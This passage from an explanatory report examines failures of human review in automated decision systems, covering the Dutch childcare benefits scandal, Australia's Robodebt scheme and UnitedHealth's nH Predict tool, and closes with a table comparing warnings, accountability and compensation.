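Amnesty probably overstates the software's role by attributing these accusations to the model. In some of the best-known cases, staff became suspicious of a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers without needing a risk score. The law would also have been harsh on any parent with incomplete papers, no matter why the office reviewed her file. Some of the parents were also on a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which contained 270,000 people according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

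The tax office ignored several warnings. It should have deleted its data on dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 its records still listed a second nationality for more than 1.4 million people, according to an AP investigation reported in NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of families at one childminding agency and called for compensation. The same year, one of the office's lawyers advised that it had acted unlawfully towards them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020. Neither 2017 warning was about the model, which used nationality until October 2018.

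Parliament obtained the fullest account. In December 2020 one of its committees blamed the tax office, ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A year later the same four parties formed a new cabinet, again with Mark Rutte as prime minister.

The AP fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros in December 2021 over the nationality data, and 3.7 million in April 2022 over the blacklist. The state secretary responsible for benefits called the first fine "very painful" and did not contest it, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Tax office fined €2.75 million for privacy violations in benefits scandal* (2021). A lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons questioned whether the fine meant much, since the money returns to the general budget that funds the tax office. Both fines were for the data the office held and used, not for sending officials a score without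 reasons, even though the lack of reasons made it much harder for officials to protect anybody.

Under a scheme announced in December 2020, parents the office had wronged received at least 30,000 euros each. The authorities have recognised about 40,000 of these parents, and many waited years longer for an assessment of their actual losses.

### Robodebt

Australia's government removed human checks on welfare debts to save money. Benefits there depend on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. When the annual figure did not match what a recipient had reported, staff used to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. They completed about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

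The scheme later known as Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and grew until the department was starting as many as 20,000 reviews a week. Software divided a recipient's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If the recipient didn't answer a letter, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the software used this average to calculate a debt.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads his 13,000 dollars over the whole year, so he appears to have earned 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 (a simplified version of the real rules), he seems to have been overpaid 200 dollars each time, or 2,600 in total, when in fact he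 owes nothing. People with irregular work are the most likely both to need a benefit and to have fortnightly earnings that differ from their average.

The human involvement that remained depended on the recipient. A person who objected and had the right papers could get somebody to look at the case, but this kind of trigger misses everyone who does not ask. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the result as "indiscriminate issuance of erroneous debts" to people who were already vulnerable.

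Lawyers in the social services department first warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention the problem. From 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, held that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, whereas an appeal could have led to a public ruling, so by accepting each defeat the department kept the problem from the public. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

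Each successful appeal therefore helped only one person. The department either learned nothing from it or was unwilling to act on what it learned. A recipient whose appeal Carney upheld had her debt reconsidered, but a neighbour with the same calculation and the same gap in her work still had to pay.

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, two months after its Solicitor-General had advised that such debts were unlawful. It also conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, from whom the department had claimed 2,754 dollars. After she sued, staff corrected the figure to 1.48 dollars by obtaining her pay records, the kind of check that the scheme had removed.

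Australian law attributes a computer program's decisions to the head of the department, so somebody had been legally answerable from the beginning. But the officials and ministers involved gave a full account only to a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel witnesses and documents, which a new government set up in August 2022. In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding.

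The consequences for individuals came later still. In September 2024 an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 officials, including two former department heads, had together breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it. An independent inspector then criticised how the commission's head had handled his connection to one of the six. In February 2025 the commission opened an investigation.

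The government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from more than 430,000 people. It refunded roughly 750 million they had already paid, cancelled the rest, and in November 2020 settled a class action for a further 112 million. The claimants later reopened that settlement, using evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Air Canada paid Jake Moffatt without explaining its chatbot, but the Australian claimants needed the commission's evidence to get most of their compensation. Two young men took their own lives after receiving debt notices, and neither money nor an explanation could help their families. Their mothers gave evidence to the commission.

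### nH Predict

The American health insurer UnitedHealth kept its human reviewers, but how freely they could decide is disputed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public health insurance for older people. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with the records of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Case managers follow the patient's progress. UnitedHealth says only a doctor can decide to stop paying.

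In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated the tool using internal documents and interviews with former employees. They reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the tool's prediction, then narrowed the target to 1 percent in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. The company may have applied the target to an employee's average rather than to every patient. If so, an employee whose patient needed an extra week would have had to offset the extra days by ending other patients' stays early.

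If STAT's account is right, the employees had a strong reason to agree with the estimate whatever they thought of it, because they could lose their jobs over an unnecessary extra week but not over a premature discharge. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume decisions are automated when staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, and provide oversight accordingly. That advice does not bind an American insurer, but it fits the situation STAT described.

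The courts have not confirmed the allegations against UnitedHealth. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying after 19 days of therapy in a nursing home, and his family then spent about $150,000 on his care until he died a year later. The complaint also alleges that the company often refused patients again soon after they won an appeal.

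Its most quoted allegation is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The families derive this from the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed, and they say that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. At those rates, 200 people would appeal out of every 100,000 denied, and 180 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to almost 100 percent. As with the lender's refusals, the appeals alone do not show how accurate the tool is.

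In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families proceed with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the families would have to prove that the tool had taken the doctors' place, but perhaps not that its predictions were wrong. The judge also excused them from first completing every stage of the appeals process. As in the early rulings against Workday, the court did not test whether the allegations were true.

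UnitedHealth replies that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The company describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need. It says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and it calls the lawsuit meritless. This is compatible with much of what STAT reported, because a doctor can apply the official criteria to every case she sees while the prediction determines when a case manager sends her one. Only individual case records could show whether doctors often disagreed with the predictions, and the company holds them.

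A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans had refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of this work during that period, but other changes could also explain the rise, and UnitedHealth said the report misrepresented its practices. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare had told insurers that they may not end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay and must consider the individual patient's condition. Neither the subcommittee nor the agency could return the Lokken family's money.

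### Where the safeguards failed and how long the accounts took

Uber belongs in two places because it treated two groups of drivers differently. If the AP's findings survive the appeal, nothing triggered human review for the drivers it suspended. The drivers it dismissed for fraud did have a trigger for review, but Uber could not show that this was more than a formality. In the Dutch case, a review was more likely to expose an innocent family to harm than to protect it, so adding reviewers would have made things worse unless the tax office had also changed how it chose files for review.

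In the three cases where a forum reached findings about the practice as a whole, it did so seven or eight years after the practice began. By then the organisation had already changed or ended the practice, nearly four years earlier in the Australian case, so the findings came too late to protect anyone from its decisions. Counting from the first serious warning, the Dutch account took about three years, the AP's decision on Uber about six, and the Australian account eight and a half. The Australian delay is the hardest to excuse because the government's lawyers gave their warning before the scheme had produced any debts.

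People who took their own cases to court sometimes got an answer sooner. Amato got one in 2019, and three Uber drivers got one in 2023. But they needed lawyers and outside support, and their wins did not automatically help others the same system had treated the same way.

| Case | Step that failed | First serious warning | Who answered, and to which forum | Time from the start of the practice | What the people harmed received |
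|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, suspensions and low ratings | No trigger, according to the regulator | Complaint to the CNIL, 2020 | Uber, to the Dutch regulator, August 2026 (under appeal) | Eight years | Nothing from the fine. A class action is in preparation |
| Uber, dismissals for fraud | Trigger satisfied only in form | Drivers' lawsuit, 2020 | Uber, to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 | At most five years | Penalties of 584,000 euros for two drivers |
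| Dutch childcare benefits | Harmful trigger | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Ministers and officials, to parliament, December 2020 | Seven years | At least 30,000 euros for each recognised parent |
| Robodebt | Trigger removed | Internal legal advice, December 2014 | Ministers and officials, to a Royal Commission, July 2023 | Eight years | Refunds, 112 million Australian dollars, and 475 million more agreed in 2025 |
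| nH Predict | Trigger satisfied only in form, according to the allegations | STAT's first report, March 2023 | UnitedHealth, to a federal court, which let two claims proceed in February 2025 | No findings in that ruling, two and a half years after Lokken's refusal | Nothing under that ruling |
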